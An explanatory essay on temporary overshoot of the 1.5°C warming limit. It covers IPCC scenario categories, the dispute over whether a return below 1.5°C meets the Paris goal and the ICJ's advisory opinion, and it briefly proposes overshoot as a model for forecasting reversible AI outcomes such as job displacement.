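# Temporary overshoot of the 1.5°C limit as a model for AI outcomes that can reverse

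## What overshoot means and how climate assessments classify it

In climate science, overshoot is a rise in global temperature past a stated level followed by a return to or below that level within a stated period. The level that matters most in climate policy is 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures, the lower of the two limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement. *Overshoot*, a research review by Reisinger, Fuglestvedt and colleagues (2025), concludes that the world is almost certain to exceed 1.5°C because efforts to cut emissions have achieved so little. People disagree over whether a path that exceeds 1.5°C and later comes back still meets the Paris goal.

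AI could also cause changes that cross a level and later reverse. Job displacement, the loss of jobs or working hours to AI, could rise past a stated level and then fall as people find other work. Human oversight, people's practical ability to see, check, correct and stop what AI systems do, could fall below a stated level and later recover. Forecasters who write questions about slow changes like these usually resolve them as crossed or not crossed, with no separate category for a crossing that later reverses.

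A forecasting question's resolution is the ruling that settles it, based on criteria the question's author wrote in advance. For a quantity that changes over years, the author can write these criteria in two obvious ways. A touch question resolves yes if the quantity crosses a given level at any time in the period, however briefly. The resolution of an end-date question depends only on the quantity's value on a stated date.

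Suppose an index has a limit of 10 and six yearly readings of 8, 9, 11, 12, 10 and 9. The question "Will the index exceed 10 at any time in these six years?" resolves yes in the third year, and nothing that happens later can change that. The question "Will the index be above 10 at the end of the sixth year?" resolves no. The first question would have resolved the same way if the index had climbed to 12 and stayed there, and the second would have resolved the same way if the index had never risen above 9. Neither result shows how far above 10 the index went, or for how long.

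Climate researchers ran into this problem with temperature, and over about a decade they worked out definitions and categories for it.

### The Paris goal and a word with two meanings

In the Paris Agreement, governments undertook to hold the rise in global average temperature to "well below 2°C" above pre-industrial levels while "pursuing efforts to limit" it to 1.5°C. This would be badly underspecified as a forecasting question, because it sets no date and leaves unclear whether a temporary breach counts. Reisinger and colleagues point out that the agreement neither mentions overshoot nor rules it out. The dispute over whether an overshoot misses the goal stems from this omission.

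The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, measures global warming as an average over 20 or 30 years to even out year-to-year swings. According to CMCC's *Overshoot*, an online guide from the Euro-Mediterranean Center on Climate Change, 2024 was the first year with warming above 1.5°C, but a single year is not enough to show that the limit has been exceeded.

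The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary*, part of its Sixth Assessment Report (AR6, 2021–2023), defines an overshoot pathway as one that exceeds a specified level of warming and must then "return to or below that level again before the end of a specified period", for example by 2100. The definition also covers greenhouse gas concentrations and their heating effect, though recent research applies it mainly to temperature. In most of AR6's overshoot pathways, warming stays above the level for one to several decades.

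Outside climate science, "overshoot" does not imply a return. *Practical guidance towards consistent use of overshoot terminology* (Rogelj, Pirani and colleagues, 2026) traces the verb back to the 1400s, when it meant travelling past one's destination. It could also mean missing a target by shooting too high or with too much power. From the 1970s, engineers used it for electrical and other systems that exceed a limit. A newspaper reader who learns that the world will overshoot 1.5°C therefore takes this to mean only that the world will exceed the limit. The paper gives the example of a specialist's remark that overshoot of 1.5°C is very hard to achieve. The specialist means that returning below the limit is hard, but the remark baffles anyone who knows only the dictionary sense, because missing a climate target takes no special effort.

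Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, addressed the same confusion at the first international conference on overshoot, which brought nearly 200 researchers and legal experts to Laxenburg, Austria, in autumn 2025. According to Carbon Brief's *Overshoot* (2025), a report on the meeting, Skea said that the IPCC relies mainly on two words, "exceeding" and "limiting", and that a lay person could take them for opposites. Yet one emissions pathway can do both, because "limiting" warming to 1.5°C, in this usage, refers to the temperature in 2100. Warming can exceed 1.5°C in the coming decades and return to that level or below by then.

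Specialists have not agreed on how to use the word "overshoot". Skea asked researchers to keep to the IPCC's definition and to use as few other terms as possible. Carl-Friedrich Schleussner, who organised the conference, insisted there that a pathway exceeding 1.5°C counts as overshoot only if warming comes back down. Reisinger and colleagues had also considered other terms that year and kept the IPCC's. But by June 2026, Schleussner and Reisinger had joined Rogelj in recommending that "overshoot" on its own keep its ordinary meaning and that writers spell out the rest of the pathway, for instance as an "overshoot, peak, and decline pathway".

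The more useful part of their advice applies whichever meaning of overshoot becomes standard. They ask authors to state the reference level, the peak and the time of return for each overshoot pathway. If an author leaves these numbers out, they suggest that readers assume warming passes 1.5°C, peaks below 2°C and falls back below 1.5°C before 2100. It also helps to use "exceedance" for being above a level, whatever happens later, and to keep "overshoot" for the whole rise and return.

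### Three kinds of trajectory

Reisinger and colleagues sort the temperature paths that serious climate policy could produce into three classes. On some paths, warming stays below the chosen level throughout. On overshoot paths, it exceeds the level and returns to or below it within a specified time. On the remaining paths, which they call permanent exceedance, it exceeds the level and settles somewhere higher. Whether exceedance counts as permanent depends on the deadline. With a deadline of 2100, a path that came back under 1.5°C in 2130 would still count as permanent exceedance.

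A path's class also depends on the temperature level it is measured against. Reisinger and colleagues describe a path that peaks at 1.8°C, then declines and stabilises just under 1.7°C. It is an overshoot of 1.7°C and a permanent exceedance of 1.5°C, even though temperatures fall after the peak, and it stays below 2°C throughout. Calling it an overshoot is therefore not very informative unless the level is named.

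Two measures describe the part of a path above the level. Magnitude is the distance between the level and the peak, and duration is the time spent above the level. The path just described has a magnitude of about 0.1°C relative to 1.7°C and 0.3°C relative to 1.5°C, and it stays above 1.5°C indefinitely. At COP30, the UN climate conference of November 2025, governments acknowledged the risk of exceeding 1.5°C in a formal decision for the first time. Rogelj and colleagues note that the decision refers to limiting both the magnitude and the duration.

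An overshoot's height and duration can trade off against each other. At the Laxenburg conference, Debra Roberts, a former co-chair of the IPCC working group on climate impacts, asked whether ten years at 0.2°C above the limit would do the same harm as twenty years at 0.1°C. Multiplying height by duration gives 2 degree-years in both cases, but that total would hide any difference in their effects. Carbon Brief's account of the discussion suggests that the peak may matter most for extreme heat, while duration matters more for effects that build up, such as rising seas.

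The magnitude and duration of an overshoot also have partly different causes. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, so warming peaks roughly when global net emissions of the gas fall to zero. Holding them at zero would leave temperatures near the peak. Lowering temperatures by any large amount requires net-negative emissions, meaning that people remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. This takes large-scale removal, for example by planting forests or by capturing the gas directly from the air and storing it durably. Deep cuts in methane can also help, but only to a limited extent. The height of the peak therefore depends mainly on how quickly emissions fall in the near term, while the duration of the overshoot depends on that and on how much carbon dioxide people remove later.

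According to a UK government briefing on the scenarios behind AR6, overshoot pathways spend between 1 and 70 years above 1.5°C. Few of them exceed 1.8°C and still return to 1.5°C. Almost none return after exceeding 1.9°C, because the carbon dioxide removal they would need is too large to be credible.

### How overshoot became a scenario category

Early studies modelled overshoot to show that the danger from climate change depends on the route as well as the final level, and that a temporary excess could make a long-term target cheaper to reach. The IPCC's fourth assessment, in 2007, reflected this work but gave it little prominence. In the fifth, completed in 2014, the IPCC sorted scenarios by the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air, and "overshoot" nearly always referred to concentrations. In the lowest of that report's main scenarios, temperature peaked and declined before 2100,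 but Reisinger and colleagues observe that the IPCC treated this more or less as incidental.

The Paris Agreement shifted attention to a temperature limit. When the IPCC prepared its 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, it found very few scenarios that stayed below 1.5°C throughout. Even among the most ambitious scenarios, in which global emissions fell from 2020, most exceeded 1.5°C for several decades on a best estimate. The IPCC sorted the ambitious scenarios by their likelihood of exceeding 1.5°C and called the least likely group "pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C with no or limited overshoot".

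Reisinger and colleagues argue that this name normalized the idea that one can limit warming to a level while temporarily exceeding it, provided that warming falls back below that level before 2100. The IPCC (2026) now includes the same idea in its online glossary, which defines a "1.5°C pathway" as one with roughly a one-in-two to two-in-three chance that warming either stays below 1.5°C or returns to it by around 2100 after an overshoot. The term therefore covers two of the three classes of trajectory.

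*Mitigation pathways compatible with long-term goals* (Riahi, Schaeffer and colleagues), the AR6 chapter on emissions scenarios, kept the 2018 classification for everything up to 2°C and added finer divisions above it. Climate Analytics (2022), a climate research institute, compared the two reports and found the definition of the lowest group unchanged. The scenarios in that group did change, which the group's name alone does not show. Emissions kept rising after 2017, and the AR6 scenarios in the group have, on average, higher median peak warming than those that qualified in 2018.

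### The AR6 categories

Modellers submitted more than 2,000 emissions pathways for AR6, and 1,202 of them included enough information for the IPCC to classify them by temperature. A pathway is a schedule of emissions. Nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond to a given schedule, so the IPCC ran each one through a climate emulator, a simple model that researchers tune to match the behaviour of complex ones. This gave a range of possible temperatures and their probabilities, and the IPCC used those probabilities to assign each pathway to a category.

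For the two lowest categories, C1 and C2, the IPCC in effect classifies each pathway by how likely warming is to exceed 1.5°C at any time this century and how likely it is to be within 1.5°C in 2100. The criterion for C3 uses 2°C instead. The counts below are the same in the summary for policymakers of AR6's Working Group III, which covers ways of cutting emissions, and in the chapter by Riahi and colleagues.

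| Category | Criteria | Scenarios | Median peak | Median in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: no or limited overshoot | Chance of reaching or exceeding 1.5°C this century is 67% or less; chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C in 2100 is over 50% | 97 | 1.6°C | 1.3°C |
| C2: high overshoot | Chance of exceeding 1.5°C this century is over 67%; chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C in 2100 is over 50% | 133 | 1.7°C | 1.4°C |
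| C3: limits warming to 2°C | Chance that peak warming stays within 2°C all century is over 67%; the scenario is not in C1 or C2 | 311 | 1.7°C | 1.6°C |

The three categories together contain 541 scenarios. The IPCC assigns scenarios to categories by probability, but it also describes the overshoot categories in degrees. "Limited" overshoot means exceeding 1.5°C by up to about 0.1°C, and "high" overshoot means exceeding it by 0.1 to 0.3°C, in both cases for up to several decades. The 67% dividing line is close to the threshold for "likely" on the IPCC's verbal scale, which is 66% according to Climate Analytics' *The science of temperature overshoots*. A C2 pathway is therefore likely to exceed 1.5°C at some point, while a C1 pathway's chance of doing so is just below "likely" or lower.

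C1 is less safe than its label suggests. The median C1 scenario has a 38% chance of staying below 1.5°C at its peak, so even in the most ambitious category, warming is more likely than not to exceed the limit. The degree bands can also mislead, because they describe central estimates. The median C2 scenario has an 82% chance of staying below 2°C at its peak, which leaves an 18% chance that a "high overshoot" of 0.1 to 0.3°C turns out to be half a degree or more.

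C2 and C3 scenarios are similar for decades. Both categories have a median peak warming of 1.7°C. By 2030, the median C2 scenario has cut greenhouse gas emissions by 23% from 2019 levels and the median C3 scenario by 21%, compared with 43% in C1. C2 and C3 differ much more after reaching net zero, when the median C2 scenario removes a net 360 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by 2100 and the median C3 scenario removes 40 billion.

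Three invented pathways show how the criteria work.

Pathway A has a median peak warming of 1.57°C in the 2040s, an overshoot of 0.07°C, and a median warming of 1.35°C in 2100. Suppose the emulator estimates a 60% chance that A exceeds 1.5°C at some time and a 75% chance that it is within 1.5°C in 2100. A is then in C1, because the first probability is under 67% and the second is over 50%.

Pathway B peaks higher, at a median of 1.74°C in the 2050s, and falls to 1.46°C by 2100. It has an 80% chance of exceeding 1.5°C, which is too high for C1, but its 55% chance of being within 1.5°C in 2100 is enough for C2. It overshoots by 0.24°C, which is inside the band for high overshoot.

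Pathway C is identical to pathway B up to the peak, but people remove much less carbon afterwards, and median warming in 2100 is 1.62°C. The chance of being within 1.5°C by then is only 33%, so pathway C cannot be in category C2. It belongs in C3 because it has a 76% chance of staying within 2°C all century. Pathway B also meets the 2°C criterion, but the IPCC's categories do not overlap, and B is in C2 because it returns to 1.5°C.

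Based on the central estimates, a touch question, which asks whether warming ever reaches 1.5°C, resolves yes for all three pathways. An end-date question, which asks whether warming is above 1.5°C in 2100, resolves no for A and B and yes for C. Both questions are needed to identify the pathways that return, but they don't distinguish A from B. The IPCC distinguishes those two by how likely each is to exceed the limit, which in practice also separates small overshoots from large ones.

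The categories do not match the three classes of trajectory exactly. A fourth pathway with a median peak of 1.45°C would join A in C1, although its central estimate never exceeds the limit. The label "no or limited overshoot" covers both pathways that stay below the limit and pathways that slightly exceed it. Riahi and colleagues report that only a small number of published pathways limit warming to 1.5°C without any overshoot. Apart from the fixed deadline of 2100, the categories take little account of how long overshoot lasts. In the UK government's typical examples, the C1 pathway spends 11 years above 1.5°C, the C2 pathway spends 62 years above it, and the C3 pathway is still above it in 2100.

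The IPCC chose a handful of pathways to illustrate different strategies. One of them, "Neg", relies on very extensive carbon dioxide removal. Its warming peaks around 2060 and drops below 1.5°C, on a 50% likelihood, shortly after 2100. That is too late for C2 under the written criteria, so "Neg" belongs in C3. The IPCC listed it under C2 anyway, noting that it strongly resembles the high-overshoot pathways. This exception does no harm in a catalogue of scenarios, but someone resolving a forecasting question with a 2100 deadline would have to rule that warming had not returned below 1.5°C in time.

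## The view that exceeding 1.5°C means missing the Paris goal

Some people think governments will have missed the Paris goal once long-term warming passes 1.5°C, even if warming returns to 1.5°C in 2090.

Many people now expect warming to exceed 1.5°C without holding this view, so its supporters are easy to overcount. In September 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded in its report *Limiting Overshoot* that warming will exceed 1.5°C within the next few years. This is a forecast about temperature, while calling the goal missed also involves a judgement about what governments promised.

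### Who says governments have missed the goal

Dyke, Watson and Knorr (2024), three climate scientists including a former chair of the IPCC, go furthest. In *The overshoot myth*, they declare that climate policy "has failed" and that the Paris Agreement "is dead", and they blame the pretence that the world could keep burning fossil fuels and still avoid dangerous warming. Phillips (2025), a senior scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, is milder. She calls it inevitable in *We’re on Track to Overshoot 1.5°C of Global Warming* that "we won't meet that target".

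Andreas Malm and Wim Carton, who both teach at Lund University in Sweden, make the most political version of this argument in their 2024 book *Overshoot: How the World Surrendered to Climate Breakdown*. openDemocracy published an edited version of their preface as *Our leaders surrendered to climate breakdown. We don’t have to follow them*. They describe a period in which warming has passed officially declared limits, or is about to, and the "dominant classes" responsible accept it. They call overshoot "an actively championed programme" of letting warming continue for now and reversing it towards the end of the century.

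Many people say that warming will exceed 1.5°C without saying that the Paris goal will be missed. Inventor and Jose, writing for Greenpeace in *Why the UNEP 1.5°C overshoot report must be an urgent call*, accept that a temporary overshoot is coming and hold that the agreed commitment remains. The Pacific Islands Climate Action Network, an alliance of more than 290 non-governmental organisations, takes the same position. In its press release, *Overshoot is not surrender*, Kava (2026) quotes the network's policy lead, Sindra Sharma, as saying that crossing 1.5°C does not make the level irrelevant. James Fletcher, a former minister in Saint Lucia who negotiated in Paris, told Carbon Brief for *Experts* (2025) that anything above 1.5°C is scary for small islands, but he wanted to know how high warming would peak and how long it would stay there.

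Shobha Maharaj, a Caribbean scientist and one of UNEP's lead authors, comes closer to the view. She says in PINA's *What 1.5°C Overshoot means for Small Islands* (2026) that for years "the goal was to avoid crossing 1.5°C", but she too speaks of working to bring temperatures back down to that level. People from small islands provide much of the argument for calling the goal missed, but these three do not draw that conclusion.

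### What a limit means

The simplest argument is that exceeding a limit breaks it, even if the excess is temporary, just as a driver who speeds and then slows down has still broken the speed limit. An article published by Climate & Capitalism (2024) complains that the Paris limit turned out to be "not much of a limit at all". It objects to the IPCC's reliance on pathways that exceed the limit and return to it by 2100, a date it calls a random end point.

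Malm and Carton add that the same reasoning could justify passing the next limit. If exceeding 1.5°C is acceptable because people can cool the planet later, then exceeding 1.7°C, and later 2°C, would seem acceptable too. They expect overshoot to reappear at each level in turn. Scientists have not established how far warming can exceed 1.5°C and still leave a plausible chance of return within a meaningful time, and Reisinger and colleagues warn that this puts the Paris goal itself at risk.

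But some limits apply only at a particular time. A boxer who was three kilos over the limit a month earlier can still fight if he is under it at the weigh-in. Climate Analytics' *Understanding the Paris Agreement's Long Term Temperature Goal* (2022) describes a single Paris goal that can be read as either kind of limit: warming should never exceed 1.5°C, or it may do so temporarily as long as it always stays "well below 2°C". The second reading also answers Malm and Carton, at least in principle, because it caps the overshoot.

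The meaning of the word therefore doesn't settle the dispute. The boxing comparison is also awkward for people who think a later return meets the goal, since a boxer knows the date of the weigh-in and the Paris Agreement sets no such date for temperature. Reisinger and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They describe an overshoot as a failure followed by a corrective action that "does not cancel out the failure". Their description includes the correction, which a verdict of "missed" leaves out.

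### Harm during the exceedance

Another argument is based on the purpose of the goal. According to Grist, a climate news outlet that reviewed Malm and Carton's book, the Maldives, the Marshall Islands and other small island nations began pushing for a tighter limit in the late 2000s because 2°C of warming would put much of their territory under water. Borenstein (2026) writes in *Global warming will exceed 1.5-degree limit, UN says*, an Associated Press report, that 1.5°C became the generally accepted goal after scientists found dramatic effects at 2°C that they did not find at 1.5°C. If governments chose 1.5°C to prevent those harms, they fail when the harms happen, which is while warming is above that level.

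UNEP expects the exceedance to last for decades, with more deaths and illness, lower food production and worse water shortages. On small islands, seawater will get into fresh water and farmland, coral reefs will die and coastal floods will do more damage. Maharaj says an extra half-degree would be costly for a wealthy, temperate country, but on a small island it could mean that an aquifer "turns salty for good". Some of these losses are permanent, but the argument also applies to those that are not, because a fall in temperatures in 2085 would not stop a flood from ruining houses in 2055.

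Warming causes harm before it reaches 1.5°C. It is now about 1.4°C, and UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, cited the deadly heatwaves of summer 2026 as evidence of damage already under way. If such harm meant that governments had missed the goal, they would have missed it before warming reached 1.5°C. Andrew Weaver, a climate scientist at the University of Victoria who did not work on the UNEP report, told the Associated Press that 1.5°C is not "some magical climate cliff" and that every tenth of a degree avoided still reduces the damage.

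Defenders of the view can reply that the goal marked how much harm countries were prepared to accept. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much worse the harm gets above 1.5°C. Legal Planet's *We Crossed 1.5 C. Did We Breach the Paris Agreement?* (2024), a post on an environmental law blog, compares climate damage to a skateboard ramp that gets steeper as warming increases. If, for illustration, damage rose with the square of warming, it would be 2.25 units at 1.5°C, 4 at 2°C and 6.25 at 2.5°C. The first extra half-degree would add 1.75 units and the second would add 2.25.

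On any curve of this shape, avoiding each tenth of a degree matters more after warming passes 1.5°C. A path that peaks at 1.7°C and comes back does much less damage than one that reaches 2.6°C and stays there, yet both count as "missed". The harm argument is a good reason to consider overshoot worse than never exceeding the limit, but not a reason to put it in the same category as permanent exceedance. Fletcher's concern about the height and length of the peak is a reason to distinguish them.

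### Whether a promised return lets governments off

The third argument is about political incentives. If a return by 2100 counts as success, a government can call its policy consistent with 1.5°C while the world passes that level, and its ministers will have left office long before anyone can check. Reisinger and colleagues make this point, citing a 2016 paper by their co-author Oliver Geden. They note that UN climate decisions had kept reaffirming the 1.5°C ambition without mentioning overshoot, and attribute this to the "political advantage of ambiguity over hard limits". The IPCC's category names contributed to the ambiguity by making "limiting warming to 1.5°C" compatible with exceeding it. Sharma fears that overshoot will now become "political cover" for new fossil fuel projects and weaker targets.

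Malm and Carton trace the idea to a 1991 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who concluded that moving rapidly away from fossil fuels would cost too much and that richer future generations should do more of the work. According to Grist's account of their history, researchers then built computer models that combined the climate with basic economics to find ways to meet the European Union's 2°C limit. Adding carbon capture let the modellers allow more emissions early on and subtract the carbon dioxide later. A Dutch group used one such model, IMAGE, to show governments that even very low limits were feasible if, in Malm and Carton's words, one has "the freedom to first go beyond them".

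In Paris, the small island states wanted a 1.5°C target with legally required cuts by fixed dates. They got the target but not the required cuts, and Malm and Carton argue that a strict target with lax rules produces overshoot. They think the rules stayed lax because investors had money at stake. Holding warming to 1.5°C would make many wells, pipelines and terminals unprofitable before the end of their planned lives, at a cost to fossil fuel producers of $4 trillion to $185 trillion, according to studies they cite. That range is too wide to be a useful estimate, but even the lowest figure would give owners a strong reason to prefer carbon removal later to closure now.

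This history shows that some people had a motive to welcome overshoot, but the evidence on whether the prospect of later removal has weakened emission cuts is indirect. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the agency's October emissions report, puts the cuts needed for the lowest possible overshoot at 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Countries' current pledges, even if fully carried out, would cut emissions by only 5–8% and 11–15% from 2025 levels by those dates. Geden told Carbon Brief in 2025 that hardly any country says it wants to reach net-negative emissions, although the pathways that return to 1.5°C assume that the world will. Governments that talk about a return without planning for it are behaving as we would expect if the prospect of removal weakened emission cuts.

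The trend in emissions fits the argument less well. Malm and Carton say that overshoot became the dominant idea in climate science and policy in the years around the Paris Agreement. Over the same period, average growth in global emissions roughly halved, from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year from 2016. This doesn't refute their argument, since the pandemic and cheaper renewable energy also held emissions down, and emissions might have grown even more slowly without the promise of removal. Comparing totals before and after Paris cannot separate these causes. A proper test would take similar groups of people or governments, lead only some of the groups to expect large-scale removal, and compare the emission cuts each group then supports.

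Declaring the goal missed could weaken action too. A government with a feeble climate plan would no longer have to explain how that plan fits with 1.5°C. Rufino Varea, who directs the Pacific network, warns against treating the inevitability of crossing 1.5°C as "an excuse for accepting a hotter world". Rogelj (2024) argues that exceeding 1.5°C does not change governments' responsibilities, because each country's plan is already expected to reflect its "highest possible ambition" under the Paris Agreement.

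The Irish Times' *Overshooting 1.5 degrees* (2025) describes "pragmatists" who consider 1.5°C unrealistic and want a more feasible interpretation of the Paris goal, one less likely to cause paralysis and disillusionment. Bill Hare, the chief executive of Climate Analytics, predicts in Carbon Pulse's *We will always have Paris, even with the overshoot* (2026) that the coming overshoot will raise the political pressure at UN talks and shift the debate towards action. Because predictions differ so much, the likely effect on morale is a poor basis for choosing a definition of success.

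A government could remove the ambiguity more directly by stating the highest peak it would accept and the date by which warming must return to 1.5°C. If it promised a peak below 1.8°C, people could see around mid-century whether it had broken that promise, instead of waiting until 2100. So the incentive argument is a good reason to reject vague promises of return, but a weaker reason to treat every overshoot as a miss.

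### How people received UNEP's report

In *Limiting Overshoot*, UNEP put peak warming at about 1.8°C in its most optimistic scenario and warned that current policies would lead to 2.6°C by 2100. Andersen said at the launch that 1.5°C "is still the goal", though the world would now have to approach it from above. Murat Kurum, the incoming president of that year's UN climate conference, COP31, agreed. Common Dreams, a US news site, quotes him as saying that people should not see exceeding 1.5°C as "a new destination".

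Several headlines went further than UNEP had. The starkest was Wilkins's (2026) *United Nations Concedes That Efforts to Arrest Climate Change Have Failed*. The Irish Times ran *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost*. The mismatch is plainest in ESG Today's *Goal to Limit Climate Change to 1.5°C Out of Reach*, because the article itself explains that UNEP still treats 1.5°C as the global goal. Mogensen's *U.N. admits exceeding 1.5-degree-Celsius global warming target is ‘unavoidable’* matched what UNEP had found.

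The word "lost" may be more accurate than it looks, though. According to The Irish Times, even the most optimistic scenario might bring warming back only to 1.6°C by the end of the century. If so, governments would also miss the goal if it were judged by the temperature in 2100. The newspaper also quotes Peter Thorne, a climate scientist at Maynooth University, who said the report was more "unfiltered" than usual because UN member states, some of which have an interest in fossil fuels, had not approved it line by line. His explanation somewhat supports the claim that ambiguity suits governments.

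Hare warned in Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) that UNEP had described the problem well but the solution badly. He was not accusing UNEP of giving up on the goal. His organisation found only one passing reference to phasing out fossil fuels, and no mention of the effort more than 50 countries had begun at COP30 to move away from them. It also objected that UNEP had sidelined analyses in which many sectors of the economy reach zero emissions by mid-century.

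Climate Analytics does not think that exceeding 1.5°C means missing the goal. Its *Latest science on the 1.5°C limit of the Paris Agreement* (2025) calls the limit the agreement's "enduring, legally significant temperature goal". *Rescuing 1.5°C* (Grant, Forner and colleagues, 2025), a study by Climate Analytics and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, sets out how countries could keep the overshoot as low as possible and bring warming well below 1.5°C by 2100. Hare feared that people who read about how bad the exceedance will be, but little about how to shorten it, would conclude that there was nothing left to do.

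## The view that returning below 1.5°C still meets the goal

Climate Analytics believes that governments can exceed 1.5°C for a time and still achieve the Paris goal if they bring warming back down. Haomiao Du, a climate lawyer at Utrecht University, has made a similar argument but sets different conditions. Negotiators at the UN talks have moved toward this view, but they have never agreed on what would count as a successful return.

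### What the treaty's wording permits

The Paris Agreement uses a different verb for each temperature limit. Governments undertook to hold warming well below 2°C, but only to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Climate Analytics takes "hold" literally. On that reading, governments would have failed if warming rose to 2.2°C, even if they brought it back to 1.7°C by 2100. The wording for 1.5°C is looser, because a government can still pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C after it has reached 1.6°C. Negotiators could have used "hold" for 1.5°C too if they had wanted an absolute ceiling there. They also set no date for judging whether either limit has been met.

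The purpose of the goal also supports this reading. The Paris Agreement is meant to help prevent dangerous human interference with the climate, the aim of the 1992 UN climate convention. Lowering the temperature after an exceedance would still reduce later harm, for example by slowing sea level rise, so governments have a reason to keep pursuing the goal after crossing 1.5°C. This holds even though warming does harm during the exceedance, which is the objection raised by people who say the goal has been missed. On this view, governments that cross 1.5°C still have to stop adding carbon dioxide to the air, and they also have to remove enough to undo the excess. That is more than they would have to do if the Paris Agreement were declared dead, although that verdict sounds harsher.

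The wording may permit too much. If 1.5°C is only a level to strive for, a world that peaked at 1.7°C and stayed there would also comply, as long as governments had tried hard enough. The claim that the goal requires a return below 1.5°C needs support from a part of the treaty that would lower temperatures if followed, and the best candidate is Article 4.1.

### Why balanced emissions would lower temperatures

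In Article 4.1, governments aim to make global emissions peak as soon as possible, cut them rapidly afterwards, and balance the remaining emissions with removals in the second half of this century. The balance covers all greenhouse gases, so governments need a common measure for them. In 2018 they chose the 100-year global warming potential, or GWP100, which compares the heating effects of a tonne of a gas and a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century. By this measure, a tonne of methane counts as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

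Suppose that in 2075 people still emit 180 million tonnes of methane a year, mostly from farming. This counts as about 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. For the official total to be zero, people have to remove about 5 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than they emit.

The planet would slowly cool, though, because methane and carbon dioxide behave differently. Methane breaks down within about a decade, so a steady flow of it keeps a roughly steady amount in the air and causes roughly steady warming. Carbon dioxide lasts for centuries, so each year's removal adds to the last, for a total of 50 billion tonnes after ten years and 125 billion by 2100. Climate Analytics considers this decline in temperature fully consistent with pursuing efforts towards 1.5°C after an overshoot.

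Returning to 1.5°C by removing carbon dioxide would be very slow. According to AR6's best estimate, every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted warms the planet by about 0.45°C. If removing the same amount cools it equally, removing 5 billion tonnes a year would lower the temperature by about 0.02°C per decade. Starting from 1.7°C in 2075, the world would get back to 1.5°C in the 2160s.

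Article 4.1 therefore implies that temperatures will fall, but it gives no useful deadline for returning below 1.5°C. Climate Analytics expects a return by 2100 only because it assumes rapid cuts now, net-zero greenhouse gases by the 2070s and net-negative emissions after that, which goes beyond the balance in Article 4.1. The decline also depends on using GWP100 to compare gases. Under a metric that more closely reflected methane's short life, governments could declare a balance while the temperature stayed level.

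Some pathways in C1, the IPCC's lowest-warming category, do not reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions this century, so they fit the temperature goal better than they fit Article 4.1. In AR6, the IPCC put the C1 pathways that do reach net zero, around 2070–2075, in a subcategory called C1a.

### How much overshoot the treaty might tolerate

Climate Analytics allows an overshoot only if the peak stays well below 2°C, which it takes to mean a 90% chance of staying within 2°C all century. "Well below" has to be stricter than "below 2°C", the goal governments agreed to in 2010, which researchers took to mean a 66% chance of success. Climate Analytics bases its test on the IPCC's C1 pathways, which the IPCC notes have a chance of around 90% or more of staying within 2°C throughout the century.

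Many pathways that return below 1.5°C would fail this test, including the median C2 scenario, which has an 82% chance of staying below 2°C. A peak of about 1.8°C, as in UNEP's most optimistic scenario, would probably also fail. So someone can believe that a return meets the Paris goal and still expect governments to miss it.

In *Still Want to Retain the 1.5-Degree Target?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Du writes that an overshoot can arguably count as "alternative compliance" with the goal if people bring warming back down to 1.5°C before 2100.

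Du's main reason is fairness. The carbon budget for 1.5°C, which is the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit while keeping to that level, will run out by 2030 at current rates. Many developing countries, which have emitted little in the past, will not have reached their peak emissions by then. An overshoot would give them more time than a strict ceiling would. Du suggests that rich countries could also reach net-negative emissions sooner and pay poorer countries not to use their full share of the budget.

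Du does not think returning below 1.5°C is enough. States must interpret the treaty in good faith, which for Du means that an overshoot has to respect the purpose of the 1.5°C goal. Its validity depends on whether states meet their obligations to prevent irreversible harm to ecosystems and later generations. This makes more sense as a demand that states act to prevent such harm than as a requirement that none occur. The stricter requirement would rule out almost any overshoot, because Du also reports that the Greenland ice sheet and tropical coral reefs are likely to tip at around 1.5°C. She thinks a state would probably fall short if it licensed new fossil fuel extraction or relied heavily on removing carbon later.

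She concludes that international law does not forbid overshoot but requires states to aim for none or very little. A state could therefore lawfully end up in an overshoot, but could not lawfully plan for a large one.

The weakest part of Du's argument is her deadline of 2100, which the Paris Agreement does not mention. She derives the date partly from Article 4.1, but "the second half of this century" there refers to when emissions and removals should balance. As the methane example shows, temperatures could take most of another century to come back after that. The date comes more from the IPCC's scenarios, which mostly stop in 2100.

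### What the International Court of Justice decided

In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, what international law requires of states on climate change. The court answered in July 2025 with an advisory opinion, which is authoritative but not binding.

The court considers 1.5°C to be the "agreed primary temperature goal" of the Paris Agreement, according to the official text published by the United Nations. The judges accepted that the treaty presents 1.5°C as an additional effort beyond "well below 2°C", but reasoned that governments had since put more emphasis on 1.5°C. In 2021 governments resolved to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, and in 2023 they encouraged one another to submit targets aligned with that level. The court treated these decisions as later agreements on the treaty's meaning, which international law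 allows judges to use when interpreting a treaty.

In its reasoning on the temperature goal and national climate plans, the court did not settle whether an overshoot is compatible with the goal, and the word "overshoot" appears there only in a quotation. The judges knew that an overshoot was likely. In their review of the science, they cited the IPCC's finding that even with very low emissions, warming will more likely than not reach 1.5°C before 2040, and its best estimate that warming in that case will be 1.4°C at the end of the century. They drew no conclusion from these figures about whether returning below 1.5°C would meet the goal.

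The judges quote the 2023 decision, in which governments described the emission cuts needed for "limiting global warming to 1.5°C with no or limited overshoot". If such decisions help determine the treaty's meaning, this one suggests that warming can be limited to 1.5°C even with a limited overshoot. But one paragraph earlier, the judges say the treaty's purpose is to "hold" warming below 1.5°C, which applies the stronger verb to the lower temperature. Taken literally, that would rule out ever exceeding 1.5°C.

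I would not rest much on either phrase.

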